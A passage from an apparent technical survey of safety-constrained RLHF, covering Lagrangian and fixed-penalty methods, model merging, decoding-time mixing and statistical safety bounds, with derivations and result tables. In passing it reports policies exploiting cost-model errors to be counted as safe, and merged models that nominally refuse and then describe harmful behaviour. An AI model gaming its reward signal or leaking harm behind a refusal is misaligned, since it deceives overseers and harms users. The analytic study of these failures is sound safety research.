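In the 100-prompt example, the average of $\max(C,0)$ is 0.5, and no improvement on the 99 safe prompts can reduce it. During training, the algorithm scores the safe responses in each batch by the helpfulness reward alone and the unsafe ones by $(R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises with the average excess, up to a limit, and never falls.

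Peng and colleagues prove that if the multiplier $\lambda$ has no upper limit, this problem is equivalent to requiring every response to have a cost of at most zero. Any policy with a positive average excess then has an infinitely bad score, so only policies with no excess remain. They note that strict constraints may violate Slater's condition, which is why they don't treat $\lambda$ as an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. With a KL penalty, however, the optimal policy for any finite $\lambda$ still produces some unsafe responses. In their experiments they capped $\lambda$ at 15 for one model and 80 for the other, so the equivalence holds only approximately.

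Once $\lambda$ reaches its upper limit, the method maximizes a weighted sum of helpfulness and the ethical reward $-\max(C,0)$. Every response with a negative cost then has the same ethical value, so a refusal and a careful answer with negative costs differ only in helpfulness, as they do with binary labels. Near-ties can still occur when the cost is just above zero. Ruling out a response with a cost of 0.01 that is 2 points more helpful than a safe one would require a weight above 200, which is more than either upper limit.

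Peng and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which uses DPO to train for helpfulness and safety one after the other:

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
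| | Rectified | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | Rectified | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Alpaca-7B, the average costs of Safe RLHF and the rectified method differ by only about 1.4 points, yet Safe RLHF has more than twice as many unsafe responses by the cost model's count. We would expect this if the averages were hiding the worst cases. The same cost model also supplied the training signal, so responses that exploit its errors could be counted as safe. GPT-4o gave lower safety rates for every model, but it mostly judged responses to different and more deliberately harmful prompts. Its ratings also favoured the rectified method. The comparison on Llama3.2-3B is cleaner because Peng and colleagues trained all the models themselves, whereas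 for Alpaca-7B they used published Safe RLHF and SACPO models that had different training settings.

### Why the last model can miss the limit

Even if the developer wants an average limit, the model at the end of training may not meet it. In the two-response example without a KL penalty, a developer might allow an unsafe rate of 30%. The best policy always gives the unsafe response when $\lambda<2$ and never gives it when $\lambda>2$, so a 30% rate is optimal only at $\lambda=2$, where the two responses score equally.

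If the multiplier starts at 1.995 and each round fully trains a model, then changes the multiplier by a tenth of that model's excess, the first model always gives the unsafe response. Its excess of 0.7 raises the multiplier to 2.065. The next three models always give the safe response, and each lowers the multiplier by 0.03, until it reaches 1.975. The next model is always unsafe again. The pattern repeats every ten rounds, with three models that are always unsafe and seven that are always safe.

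The unsafe rate averages exactly 30% over the ten rounds, but no single model has that rate. To use a guarantee about the average, a developer would have to keep all ten models and choose one at random for each conversation. Averaging the models' parameters does not generally average their behaviour.

Pandit and colleagues object to Lagrangian methods on these grounds. But a KL penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with $\lambda$, so the multiplier can settle. Near a target rate $p$, the unsafe rate falls by $p(1-p)/\beta$ for each unit of $\lambda$, and the error shrinks from round to round if the step size satisfies

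$$\alpha<\frac{2\beta}{p(1-p)}.$$

For $p=0.3$, the limit on $\alpha$ is 0.95 when $\beta=0.1$ and 0.095 when $\beta=0.01$. With the example's step size of 0.1, the updates would therefore converge in the first case and oscillate in the second.

Another source of oscillation in real training is that the language model takes only a small step between multiplier updates. The multiplier can therefore keep rising after it is high enough, because the model has not yet adjusted to it. The moving average of costs adds to this delay.

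### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues avoid these adjustments. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, uses a fixed $\lambda$ and applies it only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-b,\,0\big).$$

The fixed penalty is the closest of this section's methods to the ethical weight, because a large enough constant is supposed to ensure the result.

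To see what it guarantees, let $\pi^*$ be the most helpful policy within the limit and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the penalised objective. Let $v$ be the amount by which $\hat\pi$ exceeds the limit. Since $\pi^*$ incurs no penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R]-\lambda v\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R].$$

So $\hat\pi$ is at least as helpful as $\pi^*$, and its excess satisfies

$$v\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]}{\lambda}.$$

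Pandit and colleagues assume that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and conclude that $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the excess at or below $\epsilon$. But their proof also requires $\pi^*$ to have a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be negative, the condition has to be $\lambda\ge 2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

A counterexample with $R_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ confirms this. A safe response has a reward of −1 and a cost exactly at the limit. An unsafe response has a reward of 1 and a cost 0.15 above the limit. With $\lambda=R_{\max}/\epsilon=10$, always giving the unsafe response scores $1-1.5=-0.5$, which is higher than the safe response's −1, and any policy that mixes the two responses scores below −0.5. The optimal policy therefore exceeds the limit by 0.15, more than the guaranteed maximum of 0.1. With $\lambda=20$, the unsafe response scores −2, so the safe response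 is optimal.

The correction matters because reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so the penalty should be based on the range $M$ of the scores. A penalty of at least $M/\epsilon$ is always enough. This resembles the cruder bound $M/\delta$ for ethical MDPs.

When a finite multiplier exists, a stronger result holds. At the price $\lambda^*$, no policy beats $\pi^*$, so every policy satisfies

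$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]+\lambda^*\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-b\big).$$

A policy that exceeds the limit by $v>0$ therefore has a penalised score at least $(\lambda-\lambda^*)v$ below that of $\pi^*$. Any $\lambda$ above $\lambda^*$ rules out every violation, however small. Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty. At the strictest limit the average cost can never be below $b$, so the maximum in the objective has no effect, and the objective is an ordinary weighted sum with the exact penalty as the ethical weight.

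The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which Pandit and colleagues add for training. If $D$ is the average divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference model, the same argument gives

$$v\le\frac{M+\beta D}{\lambda}.$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that the reference model gives one time in a million, the extra term is 1.38 with $\beta=0.1$, so the correction is usually modest. But $\hat\pi$ is no longer certain to be at least as helpful as $\pi^*$, because its advantage may come partly from a smaller divergence from the reference model. No exact penalty exists at the strictest limit either.

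The limit still applies to an average, so in the 100-prompt example the penalty would be zero. The new cost model reduces this problem because its scores are estimated probabilities of harm, which cannot be negative. If the average cost is at most 0.05, at most 5% of responses can have a cost of 1.

### The penalty in practice

Pandit and colleagues trained with $\lambda=20$, which they chose by experiment rather than from the bound. If helpfulness scores span 20 points, the corrected bound allows an excess of 1, which guarantees nothing about costs between 0 and 1. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.05, $\lambda$ would have to be 400.

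The listed limits, −0.4 and −0.5, are also hard to interpret. Taken literally, they can't be met, so the penalty would never switch off and the method would train on a plain weighted sum with a harmlessness weight of 20. If the signs follow the convention in Safe RLHF, the limits are 0.4 and 0.5. A model could then meet the 0.4 limit even if 40% of its responses had a cost of 1.

The trained model did well, whatever the explanation. Human reviewers compared it with a Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, it won 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts that try to draw out harmful answers, it gave unsafe responses to 17, compared with 86 for Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues also tested the cost model and the training objective separately on these prompts:

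| Cost model | Training objective | Safe according to people | Safe and helpful according to people | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Adjusted multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The fixed penalty added 10.5 percentage points to the human safety rating with the old cost model and 20.5 points with the new one. Part of the second gain may come from the scale of the costs. Under Safe RLHF's update rule with $\alpha=0.04$, an excess cost of 0.3 raises a multiplier of 1 by only 1.2% per step. Unless Pandit and colleagues increased the step size for the new cost model, the adjusted multiplier may have stayed far below 20. The comparison would then test the penalty's strength as much as whether it was fixed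 or adjusted.

Their test of different penalties has a similar limitation, since it compares a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed penalty of 30. With the varying multiplier, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With the penalty of 30, every response had a cost in the safe region, but many were much less helpful.

The loss of helpfulness needs explaining, because the penalty should have no effect once the average cost is within the limit. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, however large $\lambda$ is. So the limit ruled out many helpful responses, training stopped short of the optimum, or the penalty remained active on safe responses. The last explanation fits the literal reading of the negative limits, since a large weight on graded costs favours refusals.

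Pandit and colleagues also apply the penalty when the model is in use. The model writes several responses, and the system chooses the one with the highest $R-\lambda\max(C-b,0)$. The penalty here depends on each response's own cost, not an average. With ten responses to each of 80 prompts, the chosen response was both safe and helpful for 73 prompts, compared with 44 when the Safe RLHF model wrote the responses. The guarantee for this step again needs a penalty of $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$ if rewards can be negative. A developer could avoid choosing a penalty by discarding every response whose cost exceeds the limit $b$ and returning the most helpful one that remains.

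## Interpolating between models trained on different rewards

Developers can also train a separate model on each reward and combine the finished models afterwards, which lets them change the trade-off without retraining. The ethical-weight theorem applies to policies that maximise a combined reward, but developers using this method don't train a policy on one. The theorem is therefore relevant only if combining the models gives roughly the policy that training on the combined reward would have produced.

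### Rewarded Soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) copy an instruction-following language model once per reward and train each copy on its own reward. They then average the copies' parameters $\theta_i$ in proportions $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, which gives a merged model with parameters $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$. This is called weight interpolation. The merged model is no larger than the original. A user can set the proportions equal to the reward weights they want, or try several settings on held-out data.

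The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first is linear connectivity:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)\quad\text{for every reward } k.$$

The first hypothesis, linear connectivity, is that a merged model does at least as well on each reward as the average of the separate models. The second is that the merged models cover the Pareto front. Linear connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch, but Rame and colleagues argue that it holds when the models share a well-trained starting point, which keeps their parameters close enough. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are simple quadratic functions of the parameters.

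Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B for their language experiments. For summaries, one reward model measured completeness and the other factuality. The baseline trained a separate model for each weighting of the two rewards. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for the baseline, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. Merging models from two training runs therefore came close to matching a separate run for every weighting. For the assistant task, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so they conflicted much less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

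The evidence for linear connectivity is weaker than it looks. Rame and colleagues treat the hypothesis as confirmed when the front of merged models lies above the straight line between the two trained models' rewards. But the hypothesis requires each merged model to do at least as well on both rewards as the point on that line with the same mixing proportions. A merged model can lie above the line and still fall short of that point on one of the rewards.

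### Three ways to mix two models

There are at least three ways to combine a helpfulness model $\pi_0$ and a harmlessness model $\pi_{\text{eth}}$:

- choose one of them at random for each prompt;
- average their output scores, meaning the log-probabilities they give to responses, and rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to 1;
- average their parameters.

Only random choice always gives exactly the average of their expected rewards.

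Take the two-response example again, with an evenly split reference model and $\beta=0.5$. The helpfulness model gives the unsafe response 98% of the time and the harmlessness model 12% of the time. To show what averaging parameters can do, suppose each model is a network with one parameter $\theta$, and the log-odds of the unsafe response are $\theta^3$. The unsafe rates are then:

| Share of the helpfulness model | Random choice | Averaged output scores | Averaged parameters |
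|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 25% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 50% |
| 75% | 77% | 92% | 66% |
| 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If the log-odds were $\theta$ instead of $\theta^3$, averaging parameters would give the same results as averaging output scores.

With only two responses, linear connectivity requires a model merged at equal shares to have an unsafe rate of exactly 55%. At a higher rate, it is less harmless than the average of the two models, and at a lower rate, it is less helpful. Averaging the output scores gives 73%, which violates the harmlessness condition, even though 73% is exactly the rate of the best policy for the equally weighted rewards under the KL penalty.

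### Why averaging output scores works

This match holds for any number of responses. If both models have reached their KL-penalised optimum, the formula derived earlier gives

$$\pi_0\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_0/\beta},\qquad \pi_{\text{eth}}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_{\text{eth}}/\beta}.$$

Averaging log-probabilities with shares $v$ and $1-v$ means taking a geometric mean of the probabilities:

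$$\pi_0^{\,v}\,\pi_{\text{eth}}^{\,1-v}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,v+(1-v)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{vR_0+(1-v)R_{\text{eth}}}{\beta}\right).$$

The exponents on the reference model add up to 1, so the right-hand side is the optimum for the mixed reward $vR_0+(1-v)R_{\text{eth}}$ with the same penalty. A developer could therefore get the policy for any mixture of the two rewards without further training.

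Both models must have the same reference model and the same $\beta$. If the helpfulness model had $\beta=0.5$ and the harmlessness model had $\beta=0.1$, mixing them in equal shares would give the harmlessness reward five times the weight of the helpfulness reward.

Training errors in the individual models have a bounded effect on the mixture. Suppose each model's log-probability is within $L$ of its optimum for every response. The average is then also within $L$ before rescaling, and rescaling adds at most another $L$. The mixture therefore gives each response at most $e^{2L}$ times its optimal probability, or 1.22 times when $L=0.1$. But $L$ is the largest error on any response, including responses too rare for a developer to sample.

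### Mixing one token at a time

A language model cannot list every response, so in practice developers average the scores for the next token. This is only approximate. Let $c$ be the text so far and $a$ a possible next token. The exact mixture gives $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(a\mid c)^v\,\pi_{\text{eth}}(a\mid c)^{1-v}\;Z(c,a),\qquad Z(c,a)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid c,a)^v\,\pi_{\text{eth}}(y\mid c,a)^{1-v},$$

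where the sum runs over all ways of finishing the response. The factor $Z$ is 1 if the two models agree about everything that follows, and approaches 0 as they disagree. Mixing token by token leaves it out.

Suppose both models are equally likely to start with either of two words. After the first word, they finish the same way. After the second, the helpfulness model gives full instructions 99% of the time and a warning otherwise, while the harmlessness model does the reverse. With equal shares, $Z$ is 1 for the first word and $2\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}\approx0.2$ for the second. The exact mixture therefore uses the second word 17% of the time, but token-by-token mixing uses it 50% of the time, even though neither ending that follows it scores well on both rewards.

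In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the geometric mean into a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, MOD picks the token with the highest average log-probability across the models. Their proof concerns the most probable whole response, which MOD approximates by choosing tokens greedily. They acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality. MOD also has to run every model for every token.

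In tests, MOD generally did better than averaging parameters. With versions of LLaMA2-7B trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and equal weights on all three, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than the averaged model's. MOD did worse than direct training on the combined reward when balancing harmlessness against humour. On the BeaverTails safety data, it did slightly worse than MODPO, which trains a separate model for each weight.

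Shi and colleagues also combined three models of different sizes, which is impossible with parameter averaging. One specialised in code, one in safety and one in general answer quality. With nearly equal weights, the mixture scored 22.0 on a coding test, below all three separate models, which scored 41.7, 26.2 and 27.4. On a reasoning test it scored 55.7, above all three.

### What averaging parameters adds

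If the parameters move only slightly during training, a network's output scores change almost linearly with them, so averaging parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging output scores. The difference between the two results grows roughly with the square of the distance the parameters move. Rame and colleagues say their method works because the two results are so close. In their image-captioning experiments, averaging predictions did better than averaging parameters but took twice as much compute to run.

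Shi and colleagues point out that the two operations are identical if training changes only the final linear layer. They also give an example in which the results differ badly. Part of a language model's attention mechanism multiplies two matrices, so reversing the sign of both doesn't change the output. But averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero, which removes that part of the computation. Models with a shared starting point are unlikely to differ this drastically, but the example shows that averaging the weights of two models that behave identically can produce a model that behaves differently.

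Shi and colleagues also prove that in some cases of KL-penalised training, no proportions give the optimum for a mixed reward. Even when some do, they may differ from the reward weights the user asked for.

### A floor on the unsafe rate

In every column of the table, the harmlessness model alone has the lowest unsafe rate, 12%, which is also the minimum for fixed weights that add up to 1. Random choice averages the two models' unsafe rates, and averaging output scores averages their log-odds, so neither method can produce an unsafe rate below the lower of the two. Averaging the parameters of a real network might produce a safer model by chance, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

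Reducing the helpfulness model's share also makes responses less helpful when safety is not at stake. In the earlier example of two equally harmless responses, with $\beta=0.1$, the helpfulness model gives the less helpful one 0.7% of the time. The rate is 38% when output scores are averaged with a 10% share for the helpfulness model. The ethical-weight theorem avoids this loss because it keeps the weight on the agent's own task at 1 while the ethical weight rises.

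The same algebra can reproduce that kind of weighting if the developer also uses the reference model:

$$\pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{eth}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{w}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_0+wR_{\text{eth}}}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $w$ can be as large as needed. In the two-response example with $\beta=0.5$, the unsafe rate falls to one in a million at about $w=8.9$, the same weight that direct training would need. Such a large weight extrapolates beyond the trained models and also multiplies their errors. If the harmlessness model's log-odds for some response are off by 0.5, a weight of 8.9 makes the error 4.45, which changes the odds by a factor of about 86.

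### Bone Soup

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, argue that models trained on single rewards are poor ingredients. In their example, a model has two parameters $(x,y)$ and the rewards are

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

Training on $r_1$ alone gives $(1,1)$ and training on $r_2$ alone gives $(3,-1)$. Their midpoint, $(2,0)$, has an average reward of −3.5. The best possible average is −2.6, at $(2,-0.6)$.

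Mixing the two trained models in better proportions recovers only part of the difference. The best point on the line between them gives the second model about 71% of the weight and scores −2.86. Linear connectivity holds here, since the midpoint scores −2 and −5 on the two rewards, above the separate models' averages of −4 and −10. So linear connectivity does not guarantee that merged models reach the Pareto front.

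Xie and colleagues instead train each model they merge on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one model gets 60% of its reward from $r_1$ and 40% from $r_2$, and the other gets the reverse. The midpoint of these two models scores −2.601, almost the best possible. For other preferences, they choose the merging proportions so that the training mixtures combine to give the requested weights.

This makes the extremes less certain. With a 60/40 split, a user who wants only the second reward gets three times the second model's parameters minus twice the first's. If that reward is harmlessness, the safest setting is an extrapolation from two models that were both trained partly on helpfulness.

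The experiments used LLaMA2-7B and relied only on automatic scores. The table gives hypervolumes, which measure the area a front covers, so higher is better. Rewards-in-Context is a method that puts the desired rewards in the prompt.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Two measures of summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
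| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Bone Soup | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

Some of Bone Soup's advantage may come from another step, in which Xie and colleagues move the merged model up to 50% further from the starting model. If output scores changed linearly with the parameters, this would be equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by up to 1.5. In the two-response example, dividing by 1.5 would cut the harmlessness model's unsafe rate from 12% to 4.7%.

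In a separate test on question answering with three rewards, Rewarded Soups produced a worse front than direct training on combined rewards. Bone Soup produced a better front than both, which suggests that the direct training had not reached its optimum.

### Later tests of merging

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) compared merged models with models trained directly at the requested weight. They used MODPO to train versions of Alpaca-7B with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. To approximate a weight of 0.3, for example, they averaged the models for 0.2 and 0.4. Merging neighboring models like these should be easier than merging the two extremes, as Rewarded Soups does.

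Even so, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harmfulness. Using the nearest trained model instead of merging gave average differences of 1.06 and 2.32. The difference between the merged and directly trained models was statistically detectable in five of ten comparisons. At a weight of 0.9, the two differed widely on helpfulness, but each model came from a single training run, so the directly trained one may have been unusual.

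Average scores can also hide changes in particular kinds of response. *AlignMerge* (2025), which proposes a merging method designed to preserve safety, gives examples of failures from merging by simple averaging. In some cases the merged model nominally refused a harmful request, then described the harmful behaviour at length. In others it leaked technical hints and also got worse at ordinary tasks. These are selected examples from a paper promoting its own method, but they show why a developer should test a merged model's safety directly instead of inferring it from the original models.

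### Models that take the weights as input

A single model can also take the reward weights as an input, like the one Lee and colleagues steer through its prompt. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that their models of this kind Pareto-dominate earlier methods. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Wang and colleagues feed the weights into the network's attention layers instead of only describing them in the prompt.

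These models match the theorem's setup more closely than merged models do, because training scores responses with the combined reward at each weight. If the network can represent the optimum for every weight and training finds it, each setting gives the same policy as a separate fixed-weight run, so the results for fixed weights under a KL penalty apply. If the weights sum to 1, though, the floor on the unsafe rate remains. A developer could avoid it by keeping the helpfulness weight at 1 and training over a range of harmlessness weights that includes the required one.

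*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) combines this idea with parameter averaging. Its method, LambdaMix, adds an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) for each reward. During training, it samples weights, mixes the adapters in those proportions and generates responses. It then updates the adapters using the same weights on the rewards, so they learn from responses they produced together.

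LambdaMix was tested on four models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B, for helpfulness and harmlessness. On these two models, for every baseline result, some LambdaMix setting was better on both objectives. The baselines included several ways of merging separately trained adapters. On Olmo 3 7B, LambdaMix covered a larger area than the merged models, but a method that routes prompts between separate adapters did better.

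Training accounts for part of the gap. On Qwen3.5-9B with equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness. The best models trained at a single fixed weight scored 5.04 and 7.75, although each used as many training responses as the whole LambdaMix run. As in the tests of dynamic weights, the fixed-weight runs must have stopped before reaching their optimum, unless they stayed closer to the starting model.

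Changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness by up to 1.93 points and its average harmlessness by up to 1.98, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for a model given the weights in its prompt. When Karouzos and Aletras fixed either the adapter proportions or the reward weights during training, the ranges shrank to less than 0.2.

LambdaMix probably trains least on the extreme weights, which matter most for safety, because it starts at equal weights and gradually widens the range. It also normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, so its weights are not fixed trade-offs between raw scores.

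Good average scores also don't guarantee that scores will follow the weights on each prompt. Karouzos and Aletras show three responses from Qwen3.5-9B to a question about manipulation in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and scored 10.6 for harmlessness. With equal weights, it scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, it scored 8.0 for helpfulness and 7.8 for harmlessness, so giving harmlessness half the weight made the response worse on both.

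## Statistical guarantees after training

Training usually falls short of the optimum by an unknown amount, so a proof about optimal policies may not apply to the trained model. A developer can instead test that model and use the results to bound how much harm it does, with a stated level of confidence.

### No violations in 3,000 prompts

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts independently from the requests that users will send. The model answers each one once, and a reliable judge finds no violations. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1% and smaller for any higher rate. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most

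$$1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.1\%.$$

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to repeated responses to a single prompt. They divide the 5% between an upper and a lower bound, which would give an upper bound of 0.12% here. When sampling finds no harm, the lower bound is zero. To raise it, they search for harmful responses and add up the model's probabilities of producing them. This bound can prove that a model exceeds a limit, but not that it meets one.

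The same clean test still gives a bound of 0.15% at 99% confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take far more testing, about 3 million prompts without a violation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. At a rate of 0.1%, a billion requests would produce a million violations.

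### High-confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which builds a test of this kind into training. The method divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. It trains a model on the training set under a cautious version of Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, then scores the model's responses to the test set. If the model fails the test, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

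With $m$ test prompts, an average test cost of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the model passes a limit of $b$ if

$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le b.$$

Here $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on $\delta$, the accepted chance of error. With $\delta=0.1$ and 4,000 prompts, $t$ is 1.28. If the standard deviation is 10, the margin is 0.2. With a cost limit of 0, a model with an average test cost of −0.3 then passes, and one with an average of −0.15 fails.

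The theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds $b$ is at most $\delta$. Such a model can pass the test only if $U$ is below its true average cost, which happens in at most a fraction $\delta$ of tests. This bound covers all training runs, including those that return no model, so the fraction of returned models that are unsafe can be higher than $\delta$. If $\delta = 0.1$ and every run produced a model with a true average cost slightly above $b$, up to 10% of runs could return a model, and all the returned models would be unsafe.

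The guarantee comes entirely from the test. The cautious constraint only makes a pass more likely, by requiring the average training cost plus $K$ standard deviations to stay within the limit. With 128 responses per batch and the settings above, $K$ is about 0.5. A model trained with ordinary Safe RLHF would get the same guarantee if it passed the same test.

The t-test also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when harm is rare and severe. Suppose every response has a cost of −0.01 except one in 10,000, which has a cost of 200. The true average is 0.01, above a limit of 0, but 67% of tests with 4,000 prompts would include no high-cost responses and would pass the model. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range of costs. If costs lie between −20 and 20, its margin is 0.68,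 compared with 0.2 for the t-test.

They trained versions of Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on BeaverTails comparisons. In 30 trials with the smallest model, a limit of 0 and $\delta=0.1$, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out dataset. If the trials were independent, this would bound the failure rate at 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. But the trials resampled the same data. They also include no example of the test rejecting an unsafe model, since every model passed.

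With Llama-3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 55% of the comparisons for helpfulness and lost 30%; for harmlessness, it won 46% and lost 29%. A stricter limit cannot raise the best attainable objective, so the gain in helpfulness probably came from another part of training, such as HC-RLHF's different reinforcement learning algorithm.

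Like Safe RLHF's limit, this guarantee covers only the average cost, so it can hold even when responses to some prompts are seriously harmful. Its limit is also hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that give Safe RLHF's costs a zero point.

### Limiting the distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with averages through a method called RAD, which compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Let $Q(0.9)$ be the cost that 90% of responses do not exceed, and define $Q(q)$ in the same way for every other share $q$. The trained model's costs are better throughout if its $Q(q)$ is never higher than the reference model's, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

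Training uses a looser constraint, which adds up the improvements:

$$\int_0^1\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

A developer can give extra weight to high values of $q$, where the worst responses are. One version counts only the most costly tenth.

The constraint ignores any part of the distribution that gets worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while 60% of the trained model's responses have a cost of −20 and the rest have a cost of 50. The integral is 12, which satisfies a requirement of $\kappa=10$, but the average cost has risen to 8. Chittepu and colleagues' proof that the weighted cost falls by at least $\kappa$ assumes that no part of the distribution gets worse. They report that this worsening typically approaches zero as training converges, but they do not bound it.

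They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and $\kappa=10$. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a cost limit of −10. The table shows averages over three training runs. For the last two columns, GPT-4o-mini compared responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Training | Safe according to cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
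|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Five of the seven versions gave a larger share of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The version that counted only the worst tenth had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but lower costs in that tenth, as intended. It also received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. Many of the differences on HarmBench are small compared with the variation between runs.

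RAD provides no confidence level, because it estimates the cost distribution from training samples and has no held-out test. A developer could add a test on 4,000 independent responses. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would then give 95% confidence that, at all cost levels at once, the true share of responses above the level is at most 1.9 percentage points higher than the observed share.

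### Calibrating a frozen model

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that aligns a model without retraining it. In the main version, the model writes 20 responses to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$.

To choose the multiplier $\lambda$, they sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. For any $\lambda$, reweighting these samples estimates the average cost of the best policy under a KL penalty. That cost never increases with $\lambda$, so a binary search finds the multiplier at which the cost equals the limit. As a precaution, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and used the 97.5th percentile of the results.

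The table shows what happened with Llama-3.2-3B at several limits:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost of chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
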